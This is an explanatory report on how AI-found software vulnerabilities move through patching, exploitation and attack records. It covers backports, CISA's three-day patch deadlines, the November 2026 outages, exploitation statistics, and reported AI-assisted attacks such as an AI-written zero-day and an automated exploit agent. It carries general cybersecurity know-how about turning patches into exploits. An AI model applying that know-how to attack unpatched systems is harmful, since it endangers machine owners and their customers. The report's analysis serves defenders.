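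It is probably safest to write and review a fix in private, then publish the code and the release together. Willison and a colleague did this for the database tool Datasette, working in a private repository for almost a week. Working in private is harder for projects like curl, whose tests normally run in public, and it excludes volunteers who might have spotted a mistake. Madhavapeddy's fix, for example, had several public reviewers. Losing reviewers matters because many AI-written patches fail a careful check.

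### How defenders use exploits

Defenders also need proofs of concept, and sometimes full exploits. According to *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* (2025), nearly half of published CVEs have no proof of concept that outsiders can reproduce, so security teams have to reconstruct the problem by hand. The PHP Foundation's *One Month of Ecosystem Security Engineering* (2026) describes a less wasteful division of work, in which the foundation's engineer generated inputs that reproduced suspected flaws and each project's maintainers decided which flaws were security problems.

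A full exploit can also show that a severity rating is too low. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 Windows flaws in Anthropic's study as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those 14. That does not prove the ratings wrong, because causing a crash is far from controlling the machine. But Mythos Preview fully exploited at least one flaw that Microsoft had rated unlikely to be exploited, so anyone who postponed that patch because of the rating has reason to reconsider.

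A failed attempt to write an exploit is much less informative than a successful one. Three researchers at Calif separately used Claude to write exploits for a flaw in the web server nginx. Calif's *Claude + Humans vs nginx* reports that, given the same prompt, one copy of Claude called the attack impossible and another produced a working exploit. A maintainer who had asked only the first copy might have rated the flaw too low. An attacker can try again after a failure, so a defender who wants to dismiss a flaw needs to know that no attempt would succeed.

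Exploits are perhaps most useful for testing patches. *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026) ran AI-generated inputs on programs whose developers had already fixed the flaw. Some inputs still caused a crash, which meant that either the fix was incomplete or the program had another flaw nearby. The study's system, PAgent, found almost three times as many of these cases as any other agent in the comparison. Trying many variants of the attack could also have exposed the faulty AI patch for mruby, which blocked only one form of it.

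These uses offset only part of the harm. Most of them need only an input that triggers the flaw, and publicly available models are already good at producing those. Mythos Preview improved most at turning a crash into full control, a step attackers usually need. That step is less useful to defenders, though it helps them judge a flaw's severity and persuade people to act. Before a patch is public, an exploit can help the software maker decide which fix is most urgent and test whether it works. Once the patch is public, the owner of an unpatched machine mainly needs to install it, and a better exploit does little to speed that up.

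## Getting patches released and installed

After a maintainer writes a correct patch, it still has to be released and installed on every machine that runs the program. Much of the delay comes from schedules, testing and restarts, so AI probably speeds up this stage less than it speeds up finding flaws or writing exploits.

### From finished fix to running machine

1. **Merge.** A maintainer accepts the change into the project's main code. AI can help with review and tests. If the project works in public, outsiders can now read the fix.
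2. **Backport.** The maintainers copy the change into older versions that they still support. Older code often differs, so they may have to rewrite the change. AI can do much of the rewriting, but somebody has to decide which versions need it.
3. **Release.** The project publishes a new version, often on a fixed date. This is why Firefox fixes in Anthropic's study sat in public code for a median of 19 days before users could install them.
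4. **Distribution.** Linux distributors and device makers build and test their own copies.
5. **Testing by the owner.** A company checks that its own applications still work with the new version. AI can write tests and help find the machines that need the patch, provided the company has a test system to run them on.
6. **Installation and restart.** Many patches take effect only after a restart. A bank or hospital may have to wait days for a suitable hour, and AI does nothing to bring that hour forward.

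AI also adds work at each step, because more discoveries mean more patches. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its monthly release in July, and that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch bugs that Mythos had found.

### Fixes that never reach a release

Maintainers sometimes fix a vulnerability in the main code but leave it in the latest release. In *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*, Bressers (2026) interviews a researcher at Orca Security who looks for these vulnerabilities. An owner who installs every release on the day it comes out is still exposed to them.

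According to Nisimi, the maintainers usually know that they are fixing a vulnerability, and the note attached to the change often includes a security advisory number. Maintainers forget the backport because it is largely manual work and small teams put new features first. Some projects have a label for changes that need backporting but never use it, or the automation behind the label doesn't work.

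Nisimi's search has produced thousands of results. Some are serious flaws in popular projects, but others may turn out to be harmless or already known. The evidence is public, so attackers can run the same search, which Bressers says used to be very hard and is now very easy. Maintainers could run it too, and their repairs would be unusually easy because the fix already exists.

Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, announced in September a single two-week release cycle for kernel fixes, to distribute them faster (quoted in Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs*, 2026). Canonical said the number of CVEs is growing because AI has automated much of the search for bugs and because the kernel's developers now assign CVE numbers themselves, giving them to almost any bug that can affect a running system.

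A fix finished at a random point in such a cycle waits a week on average for the next release, and then owners have to install it. Canonical therefore also aims to offer a safe workaround within 24 to 48 hours of a flaw's disclosure. If there is none, it promises to tell users and recommend general precautions. The workaround may matter more than the shorter cycle for flaws that AI can exploit within hours of disclosure.

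### An example with 100,000 machines

Suppose 100,000 machines need a patch on the day it comes out, and owners install it at a constant rate, meaning that the same share of the remaining machines gets it each day. If owners patch 90% in 7 days, the number still open after *t* days is 100,000 × 10^(−*t*/7). If they patch half in 60 days, it is 100,000 × 2^(−*t*/60). The table adds a faster group for comparison:

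| Speed of patching | Open after 12 hours | Open after 7 days | Open after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% in 3 days | 68,000 | 460 | 0 |
| 90% in 7 days | 85,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Half in 60 days | 99,000 | 92,000 | 71,000 |

Faster exploits add the most risk for owners who patch promptly. Owners in the second row were almost completely safe when exploits took a month, but an exploit that is ready after 12 hours can reach 85,000 of their machines. Owners in the last row lose much less, because 71,000 of their machines were already vulnerable to the slower exploit.

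Prompt patching is still worth the effort. A machine that is vulnerable when the exploit appears stays vulnerable for another 3 days on average in the second row and another 87 days in the last. Attackers rarely reach every machine in the first hour, so many machines in the second row will get the patch before anyone attacks them.

The model leaves out several things that matter:

- The clock starts at the release. If an attacker builds an exploit from a fix that is already in public code, all 100,000 machines are open, however prompt their owners are.
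- Real patching does not happen at a constant rate. Some machines update themselves within hours, while others are missing from the owner's records. If nobody remembers 2% of the machines in the second row, about 2,000 are open on day 30 instead of 5.
- An open machine is not necessarily one that attackers can reach, or one they would bother to attack.

### How long owners take

Recent measurements are closer to the last row than to the first two. Heaton (2026), in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, cites figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities, and the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. The share fully fixed had been 38% a year earlier, according to the security company Tenable.

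The median presumably covers only the flaws that were fixed, because with 26% fixed, the median for all flaws would be much longer. The figures are for 2025, before Mythos Preview and the surge in patches that followed, so they do not show how owners have coped with that surge.

Speed depends heavily on who installs the patch:

| System | Who installs the patch | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|
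| Database run as an online service | The provider | MongoDB patched all of Atlas within six days of detecting MongoBleed |
| Computers in organisations | The organisation's own staff | Median of 43 days for flaws that attackers were known to use |
| Devices and servers that owners neglect | Often nobody | About 91,000 devices still had Heartbleed five years after the patch |

Some devices get patches very late even if their owners are careful. A factory may only be able to stop a machine during planned maintenance. A hospital usually cannot change the software in a scanner until the manufacturer has tested and approved the new version. A fix for a home router may have to pass from a chip maker to the router's manufacturer and then to an internet provider, and the household may not know that routers need updates. Manufacturers also stop releasing patches for a device once they end support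 for it.

In the example, the patching rate for such devices is close to zero, so nearly all 100,000 remain vulnerable whether an exploit takes 12 hours or a year to develop. But many AI discoveries at once can leave these owners worse off, because each fix published for newer devices may reveal a flaw that the old ones will always have.

### Trailing-edge organisations

Murphy and Stone use the term "trailing-edge organizations" for companies that depend on old software, employ few security staff and patch slowly. In the British survey they cite, only 40% of businesses had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and only 19% had trained any staff in security in the past year. Trailing-edge organizations tend to spend much more on security after an attack than before one.

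This may have been a reasonable gamble. Murphy and Stone argue that vulnerable companies far outnumbered trained attackers, who didn't have time to attack most of them. A company also rarely suffers all the harm from a breach, since much of it falls on customers whose data leaks.

Companies that patch slowly lose little when exploits are developed faster, because they were already exposed. A shortage of attackers protected them, and AI erodes that protection by making each attack cheaper, as with the $2,000 Windows exploits. Murphy and Stone also expect exploits to arrive earlier, so a slow company that caught up with today's best defenders would still be too slow.

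Murphy and Stone's 2025 paper bases its prediction on economic reasoning and doesn't measure attacks. The survey figure on updates, 32% of businesses with a two-week policy, measures policies rather than patching. A small firm with no policy may be safer than it looks if its computers update automatically and a large provider runs its email. Murphy and Stone accept that customers of companies like Apple and Google benefit from those companies' spending, but note that many of these customers also run their own software, which no provider will patch.

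### CISA's three-day limit

The US government has responded with much shorter deadlines for the most dangerous flaws. CISA's directive BOD 26-04, issued on 10 June 2026, asks four questions about each vulnerability on a federal civilian agency's machine:

- Can outsiders reach the machine over a public network?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities?
- Can an attacker reliably automate the attack?
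- Does the attacker gain total control, or only partial control?

CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* gives the deadline for each of the sixteen possible combinations:

| | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed, not on the list | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
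| Exposed, not on the list | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Not exposed, on the list | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus check |
| Exposed and on the list | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus check | 3 days, plus check |

Any three dangerous answers lead to the three-day limit. The check searches for signs that an attacker has already broken in. A quick patch can interfere with it, because restarting a machine erases its memory. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that the accompanying guidance therefore recommends collecting this evidence before patching, and doing both within 24 hours of the flaw's listing.

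In December 2025, CISA gave agencies three weeks to patch MongoBleed. Under the new rules, they would have three days to patch it on a server exposed to the internet. The vulnerability was on the list, and it was probably easy to automate an attack because no password was needed.

The directive also lets agencies postpone much of their patching. CISA found that only 1% of agencies' vulnerabilities need a patch within three days and more than 60% can wait for the next system update, according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*. This is sensible if staff time limits how much agencies can patch, because an agency that tried to patch everything in three days would have less time for the few flaws that attackers are most likely to use.

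Three days is still slow compared with the fastest exploits. In the example, owners who patch 90% of their machines in three days still have 68,000 unpatched after 12 hours. Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, said CISA chose three days rather than 24 hours because it wanted a deadline that agencies could meet. The question about known exploitation also shortens the deadline only after attacks have begun. Agencies have 14 days to patch an exposed flaw that is easy to exploit automatically but gives only partial control, and that stays the deadline until somebody exploits the flaw and CISA finds out.

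Agencies may also have trouble answering the questions. Garrity found in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines* that CISA had published its own assessments for only 45.8% of CVEs. Agencies must judge the remaining flaws themselves or buy the answers from a company such as VulnCheck, which employs Garrity.

Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to adopt the deadlines. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, set the same date for matching rules. It is therefore too early to know whether agencies can comply with the directive.

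### The outages of November 2026

Hurried patching can also cause failures. In the week from 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, American air traffic, several banks, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) all had serious outages. Officials ruled out a coordinated attack, and many reports blamed a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The explanations for individual outages give that account uneven support:

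| Outage | Explanation so far | Link to security patching |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic, 13 November | New network equipment at a site in Arkansas overloaded an older system | None reported |
| Workday, a payroll and staffing service, 13 November | Backup systems wrote to live databases | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug | Possible, but the bank has not said so |
| NSA internal network, 17 November | Patches for PHP | Confirmed by the director of national intelligence |
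| Apple, 17 November | An internal update | Apple has not said what the update was for |

*Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) reviewed nine outages from that week and found explicit reporting of vulnerability patching only for the NSA's, though the agency itself described "scheduled routine maintenance" (Toropin and Tucker, 2026, *DNI responds after government's classified internal network went down*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, provided the detail about PHP and said that some systems had not come back up after patching. The disruption lasted three days (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*).

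It is less clear that the NSA was in a hurry. If these were PHP's October patches, as Hochstein indicates, they had been available for almost four weeks. CISA's deadlines gave it no reason to hurry either, since they bind only civilian agencies. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) adds that nobody had said whether AI found the flaw, though Wiz did use AI to find one of the two flaws that PHP patched in October.

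The broader claim that AI-driven patches are behind outages comes from a Washington Sun report. Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026) quotes the report as citing three sources, who said that bank executives and the NSA had told Congress this. Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026) reports that a congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were pushing through more patches at once than their systems were designed for. Tangermann's headline overstates the evidence, which is second-hand and does not link specific patches to specific failures.

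Six days later, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed real-time security patching for recent banking glitches (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). This is better evidence because it comes from a named bank chief executive. But Moynihan was also reassuring customers that their money was safe, and patching against AI attacks makes the bank look better than carelessness would.

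That week's failures may not have been an unusual wave. Downdetector, a website that collects complaints about outages, received 6.4 million American reports, four times the normal number. But *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) quotes Downdetector's research director, who saw "a bit of a coincidence" because large outages have become rarer since about 2022. Downdetector doesn't identify causes, so patching may still have contributed to some of the outages. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist quoted in ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), complained that nobody had fully explained anything.

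On this evidence, a patch very probably caused the NSA outage, patching may well have caused some of the banks' trouble, and the air traffic and Workday failures had other causes.

Even one such case shows why owners test patches first. Suppose a week of testing lowers the chance that a patch breaks an important system from 1% to 0.1%, and a break-in would cost 20 times as much as the outage. Skipping the tests is then the better choice if the chance of a break-in during that week is above 0.045%. Faster exploits raise the chance above that level for many internet-facing machines, but raise it much less for machines that outsiders can't reach. Owners can also install a patch on a few machines first and continue if those keep working. This limits the damage from a bad patch but causes some delay.

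### Protecting a machine without a patch

Owners who are waiting for a patch, or will never get one, have three main stopgaps.

**Isolation** cuts the machine off from people who don't need to reach it. Under BOD 26-04, taking a machine off the internet lengthens the deadline in six of the eight combinations of the other answers. Tenable's *How CISA BOD 26-04 redefines vulnerability management metrics for security leaders* calculates that this can give owners more time for 76.7% of the CVEs on a machine. Tenable sells tools for finding exposed machines, but the case for isolation doesn't depend on the exact figure. Isolation is weaker against an intruder who already controls an employee's laptop inside the same network. A hospital can reduce that risk by putting its scanners on a separate network that ordinary laptops cannot reach.

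**Filtering** puts another device in front of the machine to block messages that look like the attack. The owner does not have to change or restart the machine, so filtering suits equipment that only the manufacturer may modify. But a filter, like a patch, can be too narrow and block only the attack its author has seen. To stop every attack that exploits a missing length check, the filter would have to compare the length stated in each message with the real length. It can do that only if it can read the traffic, which may be encrypted.

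**Switching off the vulnerable feature** gives the most complete protection if the owner can do without it. Against MongoBleed, an owner could turn off the affected form of compression and accept larger messages until the patch was ready. After Copy Fail, most Linux users could disable the affected part of the kernel without noticing a difference. A home router may have no such setting. If the flaw is in the code that handles all its internet traffic, the only complete remedy is to replace the router.

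## What attack records since 2025 show

Break-ins should become more common if attackers can build exploits within hours while owners take weeks to patch. Attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, but the number of exploited flaws grew more slowly than the number of published flaws, and analysts have tied only a few attacks to AI.

### Published and exploited flaws

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE entries for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*. The tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Both counts are far above the forecast in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Monthly totals rose from 4,275 in January to 7,815 in June and 17,223 in November, according to Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026).

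VulnCheck and Google Threat Intelligence Group, Google's team for tracking attackers, both count exploited flaws. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's monthly averages up to August. The other averages below follow from the published totals:

| Monthly average | 2025 | 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVEs published (Epoch AI, to November) | 3,983 | 9,642 | 2.4 times |
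| Flaws with first evidence of exploitation (VulnCheck, to 13 November) | 74 | 131 | 1.8 times |
| Exploited flaws (Google, to August) | 10.5 | 18 | 1.7 times |
| Exploited zero-days (Google, to August) | 8 | 11 | 1.4 times |

Google's numbers are much smaller, partly because it counts only flaws that were both published and exploited in the same period, while VulnCheck also counts old flaws that attackers use for the first time. Google counted 141 flaws in the first eight months of 2026 and 127 in all of 2025, according to Greig (2026), in *Google*.

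If Google's total includes its zero-days, exploited N-days rose from about 2.5 a month to 7. Greig reports that Google's analysts think attackers may find it easier to have AI compare patches and program versions than to search for new zero-days. This possible explanation for the rise would fit the laboratory results on patches, but Google did not observe it in each attack.

The exploited share of vulnerabilities was 2.7% in the second half of 2023 (Garrity, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, 2026) and 1.9% in the first half of 2025 (VulnCheck, *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report*, 2026). Cornelißen puts it at about 1.4% for 2026, or 1,363 entries in VulnCheck's KEV list, and describes it as stable, which is true only within 2026.

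The ratio divides the flaws first known to be exploited in a period by the CVEs published in that period. Many of the exploited flaws are older, so the ratio also doesn't measure the chance that attackers will exploit a given new flaw. VulnCheck (2026) reports that only 47.7% of the 884 exploited flaws it added in 2025 had CVE numbers from that year. CyberScoop gives a more direct measure, reporting that by the end of 2025 attackers had exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 flaws published that year, or about 1%.

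The ratio stayed constant while CVE totals grew rapidly, so exploitation grew rapidly too. VulnCheck added 495 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, only 10% more than in the previous six months. If the November total counts the same thing, it added another 868 by 13 November, and the monthly average rose from about 83 in the first half to nearly 200 after that. Some of these may be earlier attacks that were discovered late. Still, the later figures weaken Garrity's conclusion, based only on the first half, that the impact of AI had been "real but modest".

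CISA's list is much shorter than VulnCheck's. VulnCheck's vulnerable decoy machines attracted attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61. Tenable's *Vulnerability Watch* (2026) reports a significant increase in the number of listed flaws that organisations had to patch, but its figures come from Verizon's latest breach study and so mostly predate the surge in AI-discovered flaws.

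### More flaws, or more people looking?

The number of CVEs has grown partly because of more searching and record-keeping. According to Cornelißen, Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI searches. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) adds that organisations have been clearing backlogs, that GitHub publishes more security advisories and that there is more software. Help Net Security notes that dips in the monthly count are often due to staff illness or holidays.

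At least some of the new entries are serious, though. In Epoch AI's data, the share rated high or critical rose from 41% in 2025 to 50% in the first eleven months of 2026. These ratings come mostly from the organisations that publish the entries, and AI tools tend to overrate flaws, so some of the rise may come from inflated ratings. Google uses a far stricter standard, and its count of high-risk flaws still rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, according to Woollacott. Those 350 were only 3% of August's disclosures, whereas more than half were high or critical by the ordinary ratings.

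Google also found that flaws discovered with AI were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run their own code on someone else's machine (Kovacs 2026, *Google*). This is evidence against the view that AI mostly finds flaws no attacker would want. But the finding is about what the flaws could allow, and to use one, an attacker must also find a machine where they can reach it.

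### Why time-to-exploit figures conflict

By one widely quoted figure, attackers take 80 days to exploit a flaw. By another, they take minus seven. Both can be right, because the clocks start at different events and the averages cover different flaws:

| Figure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck: 120 days in 2025, 80 in the first half of 2026 | CVE entry published | Earliest evidence of exploitation | Median |
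| Mandiant: −7 days in 2025 | Patch released | First exploitation | Mean |
| CrowdStrike: 88% within 48 hours | Proof of concept published | Attack begins | Share of attacks for which a public proof of concept existed |

*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) presents the figure from Mandiant, Google's incident response company, as an estimate. The CrowdStrike figure comes from press coverage that Cornelißen cites. Rapid7 (2026) uses yet another endpoint, the day CISA adds a flaw to its list, which also depends on how quickly CISA confirms an attack.

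A time to exploit is negative when attackers use a flaw before the patch comes out. One zero-day that went unnoticed for months, or one old flaw that somebody revives, can change the mean a great deal. Suppose attackers first use two flaws 80 and 5 days before their patches, and three others 5, 15 and 30 days after. The mean is −7 days, although three of the five attacks came after the patch, and the median is 5 days. If we add four older flaws that attackers first use 100, 200, 400 and 900 days after the patch, the median rises to 30 days and the mean to 174.

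The negative mean is therefore poor evidence that AI turns patches into exploits faster. An attacker who works from a patch normally can't start before its release, so even instant exploits would only cut the times for N-days to zero. The mean can fall below zero only if attackers use zero-days or read a fix in public code before users can install it. Most of the fall had also happened by 2024, when the mean was already −1 day, down from 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

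VulnCheck's median is more relevant to the question, but it can fall even if attackers work no faster on any one flaw. When the number of new CVEs grows quickly, recent flaws make up more of what attackers can choose from, so the typical exploited flaw is younger. Garrity found that attackers exploited roughly 200 of the CVEs published in the first half of 2026 within 31 days, compared with 194 in 2025 and 196 in 2024. That number should have risen if exploit writing had generally become much faster.

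The share of flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 28.9% in 2025 to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. It was 23.6% in 2024, according to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), so 2025 may have been unusual. These figures all end in June, when few people outside selected companies had access to the strongest models for security work.

### Attacks in which AI played a part

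On 11 May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page, and let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check. Several criminal groups were planning to use the exploit against many victims at once.

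Google had "high confidence" that an AI model helped find the flaw and write the exploit, though it did not think the model was its own Gemini. The exploit was a short program with many tutorial-style explanations, detailed help menus, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score.

These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and then asked a model for the code. Google also points to the type of flaw. The developer had written in an exception that contradicted the tool's own login rule. Fuzzers and static analysers rarely notice such contradictions, while language models are increasingly good at spotting them. That makes it plausible that AI found the flaw, but human reviewers find mistakes like this too.

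The attack probably failed. Google alerted the tool's developers, who released a patch. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the criminals from using the exploit. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals' mistakes probably also hindered them.

In a second case, from November, attackers exploited flaws that already had patches, so prompt patching would have stopped them. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports Google's claim that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) also reports that the system exploited the flaws without human input. The attackers chose speed over stealth and left conspicuous traces, which helps defenders who monitor their machines and can react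 in time.

Groups linked to governments use AI for similar work. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw APT45, a North Korean group, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published CVEs and test proof-of-concept exploits. Google says the group could hardly have built up so many exploits without AI. A suspected Chinese group used AI agents to probe a Japanese technology company for vulnerabilities. These observations do not show how many break-ins resulted.

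Before 2026, AI seems to have made little difference to the number of break-ins. Mandiant spent over 500,000 hours investigating incidents in 2025, and Kutscher writes that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and organisational failures. Exploits were the most common starting point for the sixth year running, at 32% of intrusions. Verizon's comparable figure is 31%, according to Tenable. Most intrusions therefore begin in other ways, such as a deceptive phone call or access left over from an earlier break-in, and a better supply of patches would not prevent those.

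### Drupal and the flaws credited to Anthropic

In November 2026, attackers exploited a flaw that Anthropic's scanner had found in Drupal, a program for running websites. The flaw, CVE-2026-132165, is rated critical and is in the installer, which a website's owner may use once and then forget. Kovacs (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Drupal Flaw Found by Anthropic Scanner Exploited in Attacks*, that Drupal had confirmed the attacks and that CISA had put the flaw on its list and given federal agencies three days to patch it.

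Drupal's confirmation of the attacks doesn't establish whether they began before or after the fix became public. If they began before, somebody else had found the flaw independently or heard about it, and Anthropic's report gave Drupal a chance to close a hole already in use. If they began after, attackers may have learned of the flaw from the patch. In that case, the search, though meant to help defenders, also harmed owners who were slow to update.

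Such cases are rare so far. By 9 November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knew of attacks using two of them, CVE-2026-61500 and CVE-2026-26980. Adding only the Drupal flaw to both counts gives 3 of 443, or 0.7%. The true percentage is probably a little lower, because Anthropic has presumably received credit for other flaws since then.

Two or three exploited flaws out of 442 is not clearly unusual. Attackers exploited 1% of all flaws published in 2025, and at that rate they would exploit four or five of the 442. VulnCheck, however, treats the small number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. In July, Garrity also looked at a larger set, using records from VulnCheck and researchers at Berkeley. Of 1,061 flaws found with AI, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for all flaws.

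Most of the 442 CVEs traced to Anthropic had also probably been public for less than four months in November, since VulnCheck had traced only 126 to the company by July. Half of the flaws that attackers exploit take longer than 80 days to appear in VulnCheck's list.

Even a final count of three would fit two very different explanations:

- **Timely defence.** Suppose 100 of the flaws would have been valuable to attackers, but owners installed the patches before anyone had a working exploit for 97 of them.
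- **Little use to attackers.** Suppose only three of the flaws were worth exploiting, and the rest sat in code that attackers cannot reach or would have caused a harmless crash.

If the first explanation is right, AI prevented a lot of harm, and if the second is right, it mainly created work for maintainers. Both may well be partly true. Many owners patch slowly, so the first explanation is unlikely to hold for all 100, while curl's experience with its 45 scanner findings suggests that many reported flaws are minor.

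Neither explanation has much bearing on what attackers find with their own AI tools. The 442 flaws are ones that Anthropic found and somebody then published, and criminals don't report the zero-days they find. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported have no known patch yet, and many are still secret, so attackers have had less chance to learn of them.

### Attacks missing from the records

The largest gap in these records is attacks that nobody notices. According to Kutscher, Mandiant found that intruders in 2025 went undetected for a median of 14 days, but the median was 122 days for spies and North Korean workers hired under false identities. Intruders using one espionage tool, BRICKSTORM, stayed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so when they discover such an intruder, they may be unable to tell how or when the intruder got in.

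Records for recent months are therefore always incomplete, especially for zero-days. If a spy group used an AI-found zero-day in June 2026, the victims might not learn of it until 2027. Some of the apparent fall in attacks before publication could disappear as older intrusions are discovered.

The lists also depend on who reports exploitation. In the first half of 2026, 79 organisations were the first to report exploitation of at least one flaw on VulnCheck's list. Patchstack, which specialises in website security, did so most often, for 70 of the 495 flaws. Garrity links the rise in exploited flaws since 2024 largely to companies such as Patchstack, which began assigning far more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plugins. Attackers may have exploited just as many plugins before, but these statistics exclude flaws without a CVE number.

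AI could add entries to CISA's list of exploited flaws without adding break-ins, because CISA counts failed attempts too. VulnCheck tracked over 14,400 exploits for 2025 CVEs and found that much of the growth came from AI-generated code, including code that did not work. A criminal who runs such broken code against thousands of machines could put a flaw on CISA's list without breaking into any of them. CISA also counts a flaw only once, whether attackers use it against one company or 100,000, so the total can stay flat while the harm grows.

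Identifying AI's role is even harder. Google recognised it in the May exploit from stylistic signs, including explanations and an invented score, that attackers could easily remove. A model running on the attacker's own computer leaves no account records for a company to inspect. The known cases are probably a small sample that overrepresents careless attackers, and the true number could be much larger.

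Finally, an attack that a patch prevented leaves no record. For example, nobody can count how many of the Firefox bugs that Mozilla fixed in April would otherwise have been used in attacks. A rise in exploitation could mean that AI is helping attackers, or that exploitation would have risen even more if defenders had not had AI.

### Data that could separate the explanations

Researchers could answer several of these questions with records that companies already hold or could start to collect:

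| Question | Data needed | What would point each way |
|---|---|---|
| Why do attackers exploit so few AI-found flaws? | Attacks on decoys that still have those flaws | Many attempts suggest that patches protected real owners; very few suggest that the flaws were of little use |
| Do attackers exploit patches faster? | Days from the first public fix to the first attack, for N-days only | A fall within the same products suggests faster exploits; a fall only in the overall median suggests a younger mix of flaws |
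| Has exploitation grown, or only reporting? | Counts from the same decoys, running the same products, over several years | A rise there could not come from new observers |

Garrity has a little evidence of the first kind, since VulnCheck's decoys attracted attacks using four of the 14 exploited AI-found flaws. An informative test would have to cover a random sample of all 1,061 AI-found flaws, including those with no known attacks, and compare them with similarly severe flaws that people found in the same products. Decoys also mainly attract attackers who scan the whole internet. A spy group interested in one ministry might never attack them, so researchers would need experts to judge separately how useful each flaw is for a targeted attack.

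AI's effect on defence is harder to isolate, but Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview offers a rough experiment. From April 2026, about 50 partners could use it to search their software for vulnerabilities, months before most other companies had a comparable model. If the number of exploited zero-days then fell more in the partners' products than in similar products from other companies, that would be evidence that the searches prevented attacks. The comparison would have to use the change since before April rather than the totals afterwards, because the partners include some of the world's richest software companies, which were already better at security.

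## Arguments about which side gains, now and later

Records of attacks cover less than a year of widespread use of AI to find vulnerabilities, so predictions for 2027 and beyond rest mainly on argument. Chauvin expects 2026 and 2027 to be difficult and defenders to have the advantage after that. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, describes a similar future but calls it optimistic and lists five unknowns it depends on. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), from Dawn Song's research group at Berkeley, predicts that attackers will gain more in the short term and that the balance may then shift slowly towards defenders.

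Others are less hopeful about the later period. The think tank CNAS (2025) says that AI has helped defenders so far but that more autonomous models could tip the balance towards attackers. Murphy and Stone doubt that companies with old software and few security staff will benefit much from better defences. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine existing arguments for each side and asked how AI would change them.

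### The case for defence

Developers can search code for flaws before they release it. If they remove a flaw at that stage, attackers have no patch to study and owners have nothing to install. Schneier imagines AI tools that find and fix flaws as a routine part of writing software, so that new programs ship without easily found flaws. This is probably the strongest argument for defence. But attackers can later search the same release with newer models, so developers have to keep searching old versions for as long as people run them.

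Owners of private programs can also give an AI system the source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Schneier lists how much this hinders attackers as the first unknown, but expects AI to manage without source code soon. Results from CyberBinGym, the test on compiled programs, partly support this expectation, though its agents also had a patched version for comparison.

Attackers are worse off when they can't get a copy of the program, as with most online services. Schneier expects this to be true of much "instant software", which an AI system writes on demand for one person or company. A flaw in one such program may not exist in any other. But some instant software will stay in use for years, and some will end up in shared libraries that attackers can download.

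Another argument is that defenders need to fix a flaw only once. Schneier writes that a patch can "deny it to attackers forever", and the same patch serves every user. But attackers also save effort, because one exploit works on every machine that still has the flaw. Which side gains depends on whether the patch or the exploit spreads faster. The provider of an online service can patch it for all customers at once, but when owners patch their own machines, the exploit often arrives first.

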